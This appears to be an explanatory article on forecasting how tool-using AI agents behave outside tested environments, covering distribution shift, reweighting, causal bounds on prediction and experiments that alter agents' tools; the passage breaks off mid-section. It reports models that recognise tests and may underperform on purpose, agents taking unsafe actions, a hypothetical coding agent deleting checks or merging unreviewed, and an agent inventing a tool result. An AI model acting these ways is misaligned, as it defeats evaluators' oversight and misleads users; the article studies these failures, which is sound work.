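# Predicting how tool-using AI agents behave in environments not covered by testing

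## Why tests leave most of an agent's situations unseen

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent reads files, runs commands, sends messages or places orders, then uses the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours. Before release, developers test agents on a limited set of tasks, usually in environments built for testing. After release, the same agents work with other tools, on other tasks and for longer. Nobody can test all of that work in advance, so every decision to release an agent rests on a forecast, stated or not, that it will behave in untested cases much as it did in tested ones. Researchers have tried several ways of making such forecasts explicit and have recorded how large the errors were for some of them.

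### What a test of an agent covers

What an agent does depends on the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around the model, consisting of its prompts, tool interfaces, memory and rules for retrying after a failure. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets responses from, including files, websites, services, users and other agents. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The guide also separates the trajectory, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. For example, an agent's message that it has booked a flight is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

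Suppose a coding agent can edit a company's live source code repository. It reads bug reports, edits files, runs the automated checks and merges its changes. In a trial on a copy of the repository, it fixed 190 of 200 bugs and changed nothing it should have left alone. If the company switches to a newer model, everyone will see that the trial no longer applies, but other changes are easier to overlook. A new rule in the harness might let the agent retry ten times after a failed check instead of twice, which creates up to eight more occasions when deleting the check is the quickest way to finish. A new option on the merge tool might skip human review. The live repository also differs from the copy, because colleagues push changes while the agent works, an old instruction file contradicts current policy, and a script in one of the folders deploys straight to customers. Nobody has tested this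 combination of model, harness, tools and repository, even though the product still has the same name.

The harness alone can alter a test result in ways its builders did not intend. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three harnesses. Two of the harnesses moved the pooled safety score by less than a percentage point. The third, which splits a question among several workers and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On questions about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, this harness lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Much of the effect arose because the splitting step dropped the multiple-choice options, so most workers saw an open question instead of a closed one. These benchmarks are question-and-answer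 tests, which are very different from work in a code repository, and the choice of benchmark explained about 33 times as much of the variation as the choice of harness. Gringras nevertheless concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

Tools and environments raise the same difficulty. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*

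Some agents that were trained with one set of tool definitions called plausible-sounding but nonexistent tools when they were given a different set. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank screens customer-service agents before customers use them. During screening, tools that would change something return made-up responses in the right format, which lets the team run 100 trajectories in under ten minutes. The screening caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. It does not test backend behaviour, delays, persistent state or side effects, which account for much of the difference between a live repository and a copy.

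### Distribution shift in a chain of steps

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested an agent and those in which people use it. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter holding only mugs and ingredients, and is then used on a counter that also holds a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. Its developers can add vases to the training data, but they cannot add every object and circumstance, and some circumstances do not exist yet at the time of training. Plaut also describes failures with other causes: some faults are present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, and several agents that each behave safely can do harm together.

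Distribution shift also affects classifiers. For example, networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. But a classifier's error on one X-ray doesn't affect the next one it receives, whereas an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this dependence violates the usual statistical assumption of independent samples from one distribution.

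Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, write the dependence out. An agent with a request q chooses its action at step t on the basis of the history

h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}),

where each a is an action and each o the response to it. An odd response at step 3 is therefore part of the input at step 4 and at step 50. Lv and colleagues call such shifts cascading.

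Suppose the command that runs the repository's checks returns an empty reply at step 3 because the service behind it is down. In the trial, it always returned a list of passes and failures. If the agent takes the empty reply to mean "no failures", it may remove the old code, write a summary that says the checks passed, and merge. Everything after step 3 may look normal. The agent also cannot observe the environment's state directly and sees only the responses it receives, as Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) set out in their formal model in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*.

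Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how earlier errors affect a model's later accuracy on a task that is hard only because it is long. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers, supplied one word per turn and asked for a running sum. All but the smallest models got the first step almost perfectly right, but even for the best performer in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Compounding explains part of such a decline, since even at a constant 99% accuracy per step, the chance of 69 correct steps in a row is only about one half. But accuracy per step also fell. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further as the share of planted errors rose, and this happened in larger models too.

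Models that reason at length before answering avoided the pattern of errors leading to further errors, a finding that *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats in its review of earlier work. This pattern is therefore less of a concern for reasoning agents than for the models in the original experiment. With the empty reply, however, extra reasoning helps only if it leads the agent to doubt the response.

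An agent's actions also change the situations it meets next. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this feedback, changing tool interfaces and outdated stored memories as reasons why distribution shift is especially difficult for agents. Models can also react differently to the same change. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) silently changed which tools were reliable mid-session, and some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns while others kept varying their choices.

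### Capability, propensity and what to forecast

An agent's capability is what it can do when it tries and is well equipped, and its propensity is how often it does something when it has the opportunity. The coding agent has the capability to merge without approval if it can work out the necessary commands, and its propensity to do so is the share of opportunities in which it does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the account that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On that account, a failed attempt is weak evidence that the capability is missing, since the system may not have tried.

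An agent that completes more tasks can also act unsafely more often. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated workspaces, the most successful model, a version of Opus, completed 63% of its tasks and tied for the highest rate of unsafe actions, at 23%. GPT-5.4 completed 53% with an unsafe rate of 7%. These results discredit the assumption that a more capable agent must be safer, but they cover too few models to show that more capable agents are generally less safe. *OctoBench* (2026) scored coding agents on 217 repository tasks and found a similar gap between solving the task and following the accompanying rules.

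Propensity also differs from capability in that it can be too strong as well as too weak, whereas more capability does not hurt performance. A reckless agent and one too cautious to act may both fail. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model propensity as having an ideal range, within which success is most likely. Their estimates of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone, though they developed the method on multiple-choice questions and not on long runs with tools. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI models requires providers to examine propensities as well as capabilities.

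An agent's propensity is harder to forecast than its capability because propensity depends on conditions of use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that tests on historical data become outdated in open environments, where an agent may meet any number of unknown counterparties, and that a deployer who knows little about those conditions has to rely on capability instead. For the repository, the deployer would assess what the agent could do with its merge rights and limit them accordingly.

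Forecasters want to predict different things. A company may want a rate, such as the number of unapproved merges per thousand tasks, or only whether the new model will do this more often than the old one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) score these separately and treat the rate as the more ambitious target, since accurate rates also give the direction of the change. A security team may care more about the most harmful thing the agent will do in any situation it meets, and a low average rate is little reassurance about that. A customer may only want to know whether the agent will succeed at their task.

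### From the rate in a test to the rate in use

Let x stand for a situation: a task together with the harness, the tools and the state of the environment at the start. Let p(x) be the probability that the agent fails in x, and u(x) the share of x in real use. The failure rate in use is the average of p(x) over the situations met in use:

failure rate in use = Σ u(x) · p(x)

A test averages the same p(x) over its own situations, with shares t(x):

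failure rate in the test = Σ t(x) · p(x)

Suppose the coding agent ignores warnings in 1% of read-only tasks and in 10% of tasks with write access. If a test has nine read-only tasks for every task with write access, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If people then use the same agent for equal numbers of each kind of task, the rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, nearly three times as high.

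If the mix of tasks differs between testing and use, a forecast can even get the direction of change wrong. Suppose a new model never ignores warnings in read-only tasks but ignores them in 15% of tasks with write access. If 10% of test tasks and 50% of tasks in use have write access, the rate of ignored warnings falls from the old model's 1.9% to 1.5% in testing but rises from 5.5% to 7.5% in use.

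Reweighting corrects this error by multiplying each result by u(x)/t(x). A read-only run then counts for 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a run with write access counts for 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted average is 5.5%, which is the correct rate. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few runs now count much more than the others. With 1,000 independent runs in the original mix, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 for 500 runs of each kind.

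Reweighting the test results does not help with a kind of task that the test never contained. Suppose a tenth of real use consists of tasks in which the agent can deploy code to customers, and the rest divides equally between the two familiar kinds. The familiar tasks contribute 4.95 percentage points to the failure rate. The deployment tasks contribute anything from zero to 10, so the total lies between 4.95% and 14.95%. We can narrow that range by testing the agent on deployment tasks, or by arguing that they resemble the familiar tasks in the respects that matter, but not by running the old test more times.

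### Three ways a test misleads

Williams and colleagues identify three weaknesses of conventional tests, and each affects the formula differently. The first is missing coverage, where t(x) is zero for situations that occur in use. The second is an unrepresentative mix of situations, where t(x) differs from u(x). This is often deliberate, because testers choose inputs that are likely to provoke a failure, which helps them find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common those faults are. The third is that the model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it. This changes p(x) itself, so reweighting can't correct the error. An unfaithful environment can also change p(x), even if the model doesn't recognize the test, for example when a simulated tool always answers but the real one sometimes returns nothing.

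Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It is distinct from the tendency to act on that recognition, and a model may have one without the other. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured only the recognition in *EvalDetectBench* and found that all twelve models they studied could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. The concept is harder to apply to a model's own reasoning. OpenAI describes a model that referred both to "the evaluation" and to "the training environment", which makes it hard to say which one it thought it was in.

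A model that recognises a test may behave well because it suspects an observer, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation harm nobody. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform, or use its knowledge of the test to score higher than its skill warrants. An evaluator who knows only that the model recognised the test therefore cannot tell whether the measured rate is too low or too high.

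## What test behaviour can reveal in principle

Even if an agent never recognises a test and every test environment faithfully copies a real one, the results may not settle how the agent will behave later, because two agents can act identically in every test and differently afterwards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a simple example using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

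Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In one of their examples, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels. An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads right therefore earn the same reward on every training level, so running more levels of that kind cannot distinguish them.

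New test levels can help distinguish between an agent's possible goals. One game-playing agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right, so researchers built levels with a wall that the character could pass through. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which is evidence against the wall being its goal. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Amin and Singh, experiments like this can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the observer can see everything relevant and design environments freely, and the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly.

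*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that observers often know neither an AI agent's goals nor its beliefs. Many combinations of goals and beliefs then fit the same behaviour. For example, an agent that wanted the coin but recognised coins only beside a wall would also have run to the end of the level.

### An agent that chooses by a causal model

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) simplifies the problem by assuming that the evaluator knows the agent's goal and has unlimited test data. The evaluator still doesn't know what the agent believes about the effects of its actions. The paper works out which later decisions the test data can rule out even so.

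Its central assumption is that the agent chooses as if it consulted a structural causal model. This kind of model lists variables, such as a patient's blood pressure, the treatment and the outcome, and has a rule for how each depends on the others and on hidden factors. It also assigns probabilities to the hidden factors. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. Utility, written Y, is a score between 0 and 1 that the evaluator can observe. A belief is any probability that follows from the model, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work. The model only has to reproduce the agent's choices, and Bellot and colleagues make no claim about what goes on inside the agent.

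Earlier work offers some support for this assumption. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concluded that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for agents that do well on a diverse enough set of simple goals. But both results concern agents that are already robust or general. We can learn little from them about the CoinRun agent, which failed to adapt when only the coin's position changed.

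Bellot and colleagues then link the agent's model to the test data by an assumption they call grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V),

where V stands for all the observable variables, P_d for their real probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the agent's model. A grounded agent is therefore never wrong about how often each result follows each decision in the test environment. It may still be wrong about why, since different causal rules can produce the same frequencies.

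The paper represents the simplest kind of distribution shift as an intervention, written do(z), which sets one or more variables, Z, to fixed values, z, in every case and leaves the other rules unchanged. For the coding agent described earlier, do(z) might mean that the merge tool skips human review in every repository. This differs from selecting the test cases in which review happened to be off. If people had switched review off only for trivial changes, good results in those cases would be weak evidence about the effect of switching it off everywhere.

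### When tests can rule out a decision

The agent's preference gap between two decisions, d and d*, is the expected utility it assigns to d after the shift minus the expected utility it assigns to d* after the shift. An evaluator cannot calculate the gap without knowing the agent's model, but can find the lowest and highest values that grounded models allow. If the lowest value is above zero, the agent will not choose d*.

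Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable, for a given shift and context, if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the evaluator can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

Their first theorem gives the exact condition. Let c be the context, which is the information the agent has when it chooses. Three quantities from the tests matter for each decision d: q_d, the probability that the context is c and Z already has the value z; r_d, the probability that Z has some other value; and m_d, the average utility in the cases that q_d counts. Then let

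L(d) = q_d · m_d / (q_d + r_d)

H(d) = (q_d · m_d + r_d) / (q_d + r_d)

L(d) is the lowest expected utility that a grounded agent could assign to d after the shift, and H(d) is the highest. The theorem states that a grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if

L(d) > H(d*)

for some pair of decisions. In words, an evaluator can exclude d* only if some other decision looks better even on the beliefs most favourable to d*. When the inequality fails for every pair, the proof constructs models that fit all the test data and disagree about which decision is best.

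If the agent has no context to consider and Y is either 0 or 1, the formulas simplify to L(d) = P_d(z, Y=1) and H(d*) = 1 − P_d*(z, Y=0). Only test cases in which Z already had the value z count as evidence. In the other cases, the evaluator has to allow for the possibility that d would fail and d* would succeed.

### Two treatments and one hidden factor

The paper's example is a medical agent that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Z describes the patient's blood pressure, and Y is 1 if the treatment works. A hidden factor divides patients into five equally common types. After the tests, doctors want to use the agent for patients who also take a second drug, which sets Z to 1 in everyone. The table lists two models the agent might have. In each pair, the result of treatment 0 comes first.

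| Hidden type | Z in tests | Results in tests (both models) | Results with Z set to 1, model A | Results with Z set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

In the tests, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an agent with either model chooses treatment 1. Once the drug sets Z to 1, an agent with model A still chooses treatment 1, while an agent with model B switches to treatment 0. The two models give the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose Z was already 1, and different predictions for the other types.

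The theorem leads to the same conclusion without listing any models. L(1) is 0.4, because 40% of patients had Z = 1 and recovered with treatment 1. H(0) is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because 20% had Z = 1 and did not recover with treatment 0. Since 0.4 is less than 0.8, treatment 0 could be better. L(0) is 0.2 and H(1) is 1, so treatment 1 could also be better. The gap in favour of treatment 1 can be anything from −0.4 to +0.8.

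The tests can't rule out treatment 0 because patients with Z = 1 made up only 40% of the total. Among those patients, treatment 1 worked every time and treatment 0 only half the time. If we keep both success rates and let p be the share of patients with Z = 1, L(1) becomes p and H(0) becomes 1 − p/2, so the tests rule out treatment 0 only when p exceeds two thirds. More generally, if the decision doesn't affect Z, the tests can rule out a decision only if Z already had its new value in more than half of the cases. Few tests of agents would meet this condition when Z is a feature that is new in deployment.

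### What narrows or widens the range

One remedy is to test in environments where the evaluators set some of the variables themselves. The paper's second theorem covers an agent grounded in several such environments and gives bounds at least as tight as those from one. Suppose deployment will fix two features, each of which occurs independently in 70% of ordinary tests. Both occur in only 49% of those tests, which is too few to exclude anything. If the evaluators fix the first feature in further tests, both are present in 70% of them, which may be enough to exclude something.

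Knowing the causal structure also helps. If no hidden factor influenced both blood pressure and recovery, and the agent's model reflected this, setting Z to 1 would have the same effect as finding it at 1. The gap would then be exactly 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the evaluator could predict treatment 1 with certainty. Bellot and colleagues also get tighter bounds from a weaker assumption, that the link between Z and the outcome is free of hidden influences once they account for a third observed variable.

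But if the agent learns only that the rules for some variables have changed, and not how, then by the third theorem no test data can exclude any decision. Data on the new population restores some information. Suppose the medical agent moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, and the evaluator knows this figure but not its cause. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least −0.55. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, suggests that information about the new environment can also change what the agent does. An agent that kept learning on levels with moved coins, without any information about reward there, generalised correctly.

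The medical example also shows what we lose by relaxing the assumptions. Each figure below is a lower bound on a preference gap. We can rule out a decision only if the bound favouring its rival is above zero.

| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded agent, Z set to 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Agent's probabilities off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Agent pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of cases where Y is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
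| Z = 1 in 90% of new patients, cause unknown | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Nature of the shift unknown | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The proxy row is closest to CoinRun, where the agent's apparent goal matched the reward throughout training. If the evaluator can assume nothing about how the proxy relates to Y, the bounds fall to −1 and the tests don't help. A further relaxation allows for an agent that sometimes misses small differences in utility. The evaluator must then find a gap above some threshold, not just above zero.

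For some beliefs, more behavioural data of this kind never helps. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an agent believes that a person would have had a different outcome if they had belonged to another group. The agent's behaviour is always consistent with a range of believed differences that has width 1 and includes zero, so it can't show that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair by this measure.

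Trained agents can nevertheless be much more predictable than these bounds suggest. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in it. The other four fifths had contained no coins during training, so bounds based on behaviour alone would not have ruled out any response to coins there. The bounds allow for every model that fits the data, but training evidently produces some of those models far more often than others. A forecaster who knows which models training tends to produce can predict more than the theorem guarantees, but has to learn this from experiments on similar agents.

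### Agents whose beliefs change with the prompt

A language-model agent probably does not have one stable causal model. Even the CoinRun agent was inconsistent. The part of its network that chose moves continued through the permeable wall, while the part that estimated future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tests consistency in language models directly, by fitting a causal model to a language model's judgements on ten tasks and then predicting its judgements on an eleventh. The predictions improved when the language model reasoned step by step before answering, so how well one causal model describes a language model depends partly on how people run it, at least on these short judgement tasks.

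Suppose one hospital's system prompt leads the medical agent to reason by model A and another's leads it to reason by model B. The agent would pass the same tests in both hospitals but prescribe different treatments to patients on the second drug. Testing it more often under the first prompt would not reveal the difference.

The theorem can still hold when an agent's beliefs change, because it covers every grounded model. If the agent rejects a decision under every such model, it will reject that decision under any prompt that leaves it grounded and with the same goal. But a prompt can give an agent beliefs that contradict the test data. For example, an outdated instruction file might convince the coding agent that the repository's checks are broken and that deleting them is harmless. To rule out the deletion, an evaluator would need evidence that the agent stays grounded under the prompts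 and files it will meet in use. Treating the prompt as one more variable doesn't solve this problem, because the test data don't constrain the preference gap for prompts that never occurred in testing.

Tests reveal less if an agent's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests may then fit several hypotheses about the agent's values that imply different behaviour outside the tests. This argument assumes that the hypotheses considered are varied enough to include such cases. The assumption is reasonable for a proof about what is possible, but it does not establish how common such agents are.

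An evaluator could ask the agent what it believes. Bellot and colleagues leave out this evidence because an agent may not do what it says. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check whether an agent acts on the beliefs it reports. An evaluator collects all the cases in which the coding agent reports a 70% chance that a merge is safe. If the merges it makes turn out safe more often than those it declines, its choices reflect information missing from its reports. No approximately rational agent could hold the reported beliefs and act this way.

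Evidence from inside the network has a similar weakness. Researchers can often decode a fact from a model's internal activity, but *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) stresses that this shows only that the information is available, not that it governs the action. The study therefore also alters the internal activity and the written reasoning to test whether the agent's actions change.

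### Where the theory stops

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* uses proofs and calculated examples, so it reports no forecast error for a trained agent. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may lack the consistency and rationality they assume. An agent trained never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, would not fit the framework either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats how to define goals and beliefs as an open mathematical question, and presents an account of agents as active predictors alongside the one based on utility.

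The most serious limitation for agents that use tools over many steps is that the models contain no feedback loops. Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. Giving every step its own variables would remove the loops, but the condition would then depend on how frequently a whole sequence of tool responses occurred in testing, and that frequency is close to zero for a long trajectory.

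The theorems also assume unlimited data on the results of every decision, including those the agent rarely takes. If the coding agent never deleted a check during its trial, the evaluator would need another way to find out what deleting one does. The bounds also don't give probabilities, so a range from −0.4 to +0.8 doesn't mean that treatment 1 is twice as likely as treatment 0.

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but related work disagrees about how much behaviour reveals. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) tried to infer the characters of language-model agents from over 1.5 million sequences of actions. It identified what the agents were pursuing with 98–100% accuracy, but identified how they interpreted their objectives with at most 34% accuracy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that goal-directedness is an objective,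 measurable property. On this view, attributing a goal to an agent only expresses how well a formal model fits it. Bellot and colleagues could accept much of that, since they claim only that a causal model tracks the agent's choices. However, their bounds hold after a shift only if the same model still fits.

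## Changing the tools an agent was trained on

Researchers can learn which habits training produces by training an agent on a fixed set of tools, changing the tools, and comparing its results before and after. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this with two agents built from the same model. The simplest forecast is that each agent will do as well with the altered tools as with the originals, and any drop in accuracy is the error of that forecast.

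### Two agents and twelve tools

Both agents started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One copy learned to reproduce successful runs through supervised fine-tuning. The other learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mostly on the final answer. Both trained on 6,050 tasks until their accuracy levelled off, and the researchers tested them on another 880.

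The tasks were to find facts about places in Beijing, such as a phone number, a distance or a ticket price. Each of the 12 tools did one lookup or calculation. No tool could look up a phone number by a place's name, for example, so an agent had to look up the place's coordinates and then use them to find the number. Everything ran in a sandbox, where the researchers controlled every response. They replaced names and phone numbers with random strings so that an agent couldn't answer from memory, and they kept all the variations used in testing out of the training data.

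Lv and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift:

- **Requests.** A user asks for the "meter gap" between two points instead of the distance, or surrounds the question with small talk.
- **Tool sets.** A tool gets a new name, a new rule or new prerequisites.
- **Tool responses.** A lookup that used to return coordinates returns nothing, or an error.
- **Domain.** Requests, tools and responses all change together while the structure of the task stays the same. The address tools become tools for medical registration, but an agent still gets from a name to coordinates and from coordinates to a phone number.

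The table gives each agent's accuracy at the end of training. Where it gives a range, the researchers altered one of several tools at a time. Many tasks never needed the altered tool, so accuracy fell further on the tasks that did need it.

| Change | Supervised agent | Reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% |
| Small talk around the request | 75% | 61% |
| Tool renamed with a synonym | 75–82% | 88–92% |
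| Tool name replaced by a random identifier | 60–68% | 79–91% |
| Familiar name, description now rules out the old use | 41–57% | 64–74% |
| Calculation rule changed | 69–76% | 92–93% |
| Order of dependencies reversed | 40% | 44% |
| Tool returns nothing | 46–62% | 50–69% |
| Tool returns an error that names a replacement | 49–65% | 89–90% |
| New domain, same structure | 59% | 88% |

Accuracy on the original tasks poorly predicted how the agents would compare after a change. The reinforcement-learning agent was 9 points ahead on the original tasks, but afterward it was anywhere from 40 points ahead to 14 points behind, depending on the change.

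### Names, descriptions and rules

When the researchers renamed `get_adult_cost_by_name` with a synonym, the supervised agent lost 4 points. When they only inserted a "1", making it `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the agent lost 15 points, and the share of its tool calls that were invalid rose from about 0.5% to 17%. A person comparing the names would probably have expected the synonym to cause the larger drop. The reinforcement-learning agent lost at most 4 points in either case.

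When a tool's name is a random identifier such as `Tool_a2fb`, an agent can learn what the tool does only from its description. With these names, the supervised agent lost 14 to 22 points and the reinforcement-learning agent lost 0 to 12.

The most damaging change to names and descriptions was to keep a tool's familiar name, rewrite its description to rule out the old use, and supply a new tool for that use. For example, the coordinates tool, according to its new description, returned only the location of the Eiffel Tower, for testing connections. In one transcript, an agent still called it for a place in Beijing and gave the result as its answer.

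Lv and colleagues attribute such failures to "symbolic anchoring", a reliance on memorised names instead of descriptions. This explanation fits the supervised agent, which often called the forbidden tools, better than it fits the reinforcement-learning agent. The reinforcement-learning agent almost never called the forbidden coordinates tool, yet its accuracy still fell by 18 points and it made fewer calls per task. It seems to have avoided the forbidden tool without always using the replacement.

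The trap also shows why results from an early version of an agent can mislead. Early in reinforcement learning, the agent kept on average 89% of its ordinary accuracy when it met the trap. If that proportion had held, the finished agent's accuracy with the trap would have been about 82%, but it averaged 69%. Lv and colleagues describe a similar decline for the supervised agent, but in their figures the proportion it kept rose with training for two of the three tools.

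Next, the researchers changed a rule inside two tools. The adult-ticket tool had returned half the original price in training, but its description now gave the factor as 0.1. The reinforcement-learning agent applied the new rule with no drop in score, while the supervised agent lost 13 points. In one transcript, the supervised agent stated the new factor correctly and set out to divide 18.8 by 0.1, but wrote 94, the answer for a factor of 0.2.

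Both agents lost about half their accuracy when the researchers reversed the dependencies between tools, even though the tool descriptions set out the new order. In training, the tools led from a name to coordinates, from coordinates to a phone number and from a phone number back to a name. In the test, every link ran the other way, so an agent could get a phone number from a name in one step but needed two steps to get coordinates. The transcripts show that the agents often acted as if the old links still existed.

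### Failed tools and impossible tasks

To measure how quickly an agent abandons a failed tool, Lv and colleagues use an exploration score:

score = e^−(n − 1)

where n is the number of invalid attempts. An agent that switches after one failure scores 1, and an agent that switches after two scores 0.37. The formula never reaches zero, but the results include zeros, which presumably stand for agents that never switched.

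In one set of tests, a tool returned nothing, although a spare tool could do the same job. The supervised agent's accuracy fell 20 to 36 points from its level when the spare was present and nothing failed. The reinforcement-learning agent's fell 20 to 39 points, so reinforcement learning gave no clear protection. The coding agent described earlier faces the same difficulty when its checks return an empty reply, because nothing in the reply marks it as a failure.

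When an error message named a replacement, the reinforcement-learning agent switched to it almost every time, with exploration scores of 0.99 or higher and no loss of accuracy. The supervised agent scored between 0.12 and 0.32, although the original model, before either kind of training, had scored between 0.72 and 1. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on ordinary tasks from 29% to 82% but largely removed this useful response to errors. Lv and colleagues suggest that the model learned to continue regardless of what a tool returned, because every tool response in the worked examples confirmed that the plan was succeeding.

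Switching promptly did not guarantee success. When the distance tool started requiring a different parameter value and its error message gave that value, the reinforcement-learning agent had a perfect exploration score, but its accuracy was 23 points below normal.

Some test tasks were impossible, either because the request lacked necessary information or because an essential tool had failed and had no substitute. The refusal rate is the share of these tasks in which the agent recognises that it can't give an answer. After a fatal tool error, it was 12% for the original model, 0.2% for the supervised agent and also low for the reinforcement-learning agent. In the transcripts, the supervised agent invented a distance and presented it as the tool's result, while the reinforcement-learning agent noted that the tool was unavailable, then sometimes refused and sometimes offered a guess of 10,000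 metres. The reinforcement-learning agent's training reward was designed for tasks that all had answers, so the agent had never been rewarded for refusing.

### Training with disturbances

As a remedy, Lv and colleagues propose Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning, which adds disturbed runs to the supervised training data. By default, these make up 30% of the data. Some contain an unexpected response, such as a redirection to another tool, followed by the right correction. Others contain a fatal error followed by a refusal. In the rest, another model has reworded the tools' names and descriptions.

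After this training, the loss from the trap fell from 50% of ordinary accuracy to 4%, and the refusal rate after fatal errors rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The agent's accuracy on solvable tasks suggests that it had not just learned to refuse everything. The paper also reports that the loss fell from 45% to 5% for redirections and from 28% to 10% for reversed dependencies. However, in its detailed results the original loss from reversed dependencies is 52%, and the figures for redirections don't match either, so the size of these two improvements is uncertain.

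The remedy worked best on the kinds of disturbance included in the training data. Training only on fatal errors brought the refusal rate to 99% but left a 37% loss from redirections. Training only on unexpected responses reduced the loss from redirections to 3% but left the refusal rate below 2%. Since the full remedy trained the agent on both redirections and fatal errors, the agent's success with them in testing is weak evidence of how it would handle disturbances that nobody anticipated. The improvement on reversed dependencies is more encouraging, because they were not in the training data.

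### Silent failures in newer models

Ye tested much stronger models with a method borrowed from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists change the sorting rule without telling the participant. The agents scheduled meetings with three groups of calendar tools. The groups had the same inputs and outputs but different names and descriptions, and only one group worked at a time. Calls to the others returned a bare failure message. The working group changed at turn 15 and could change again at turns 40 and 65.

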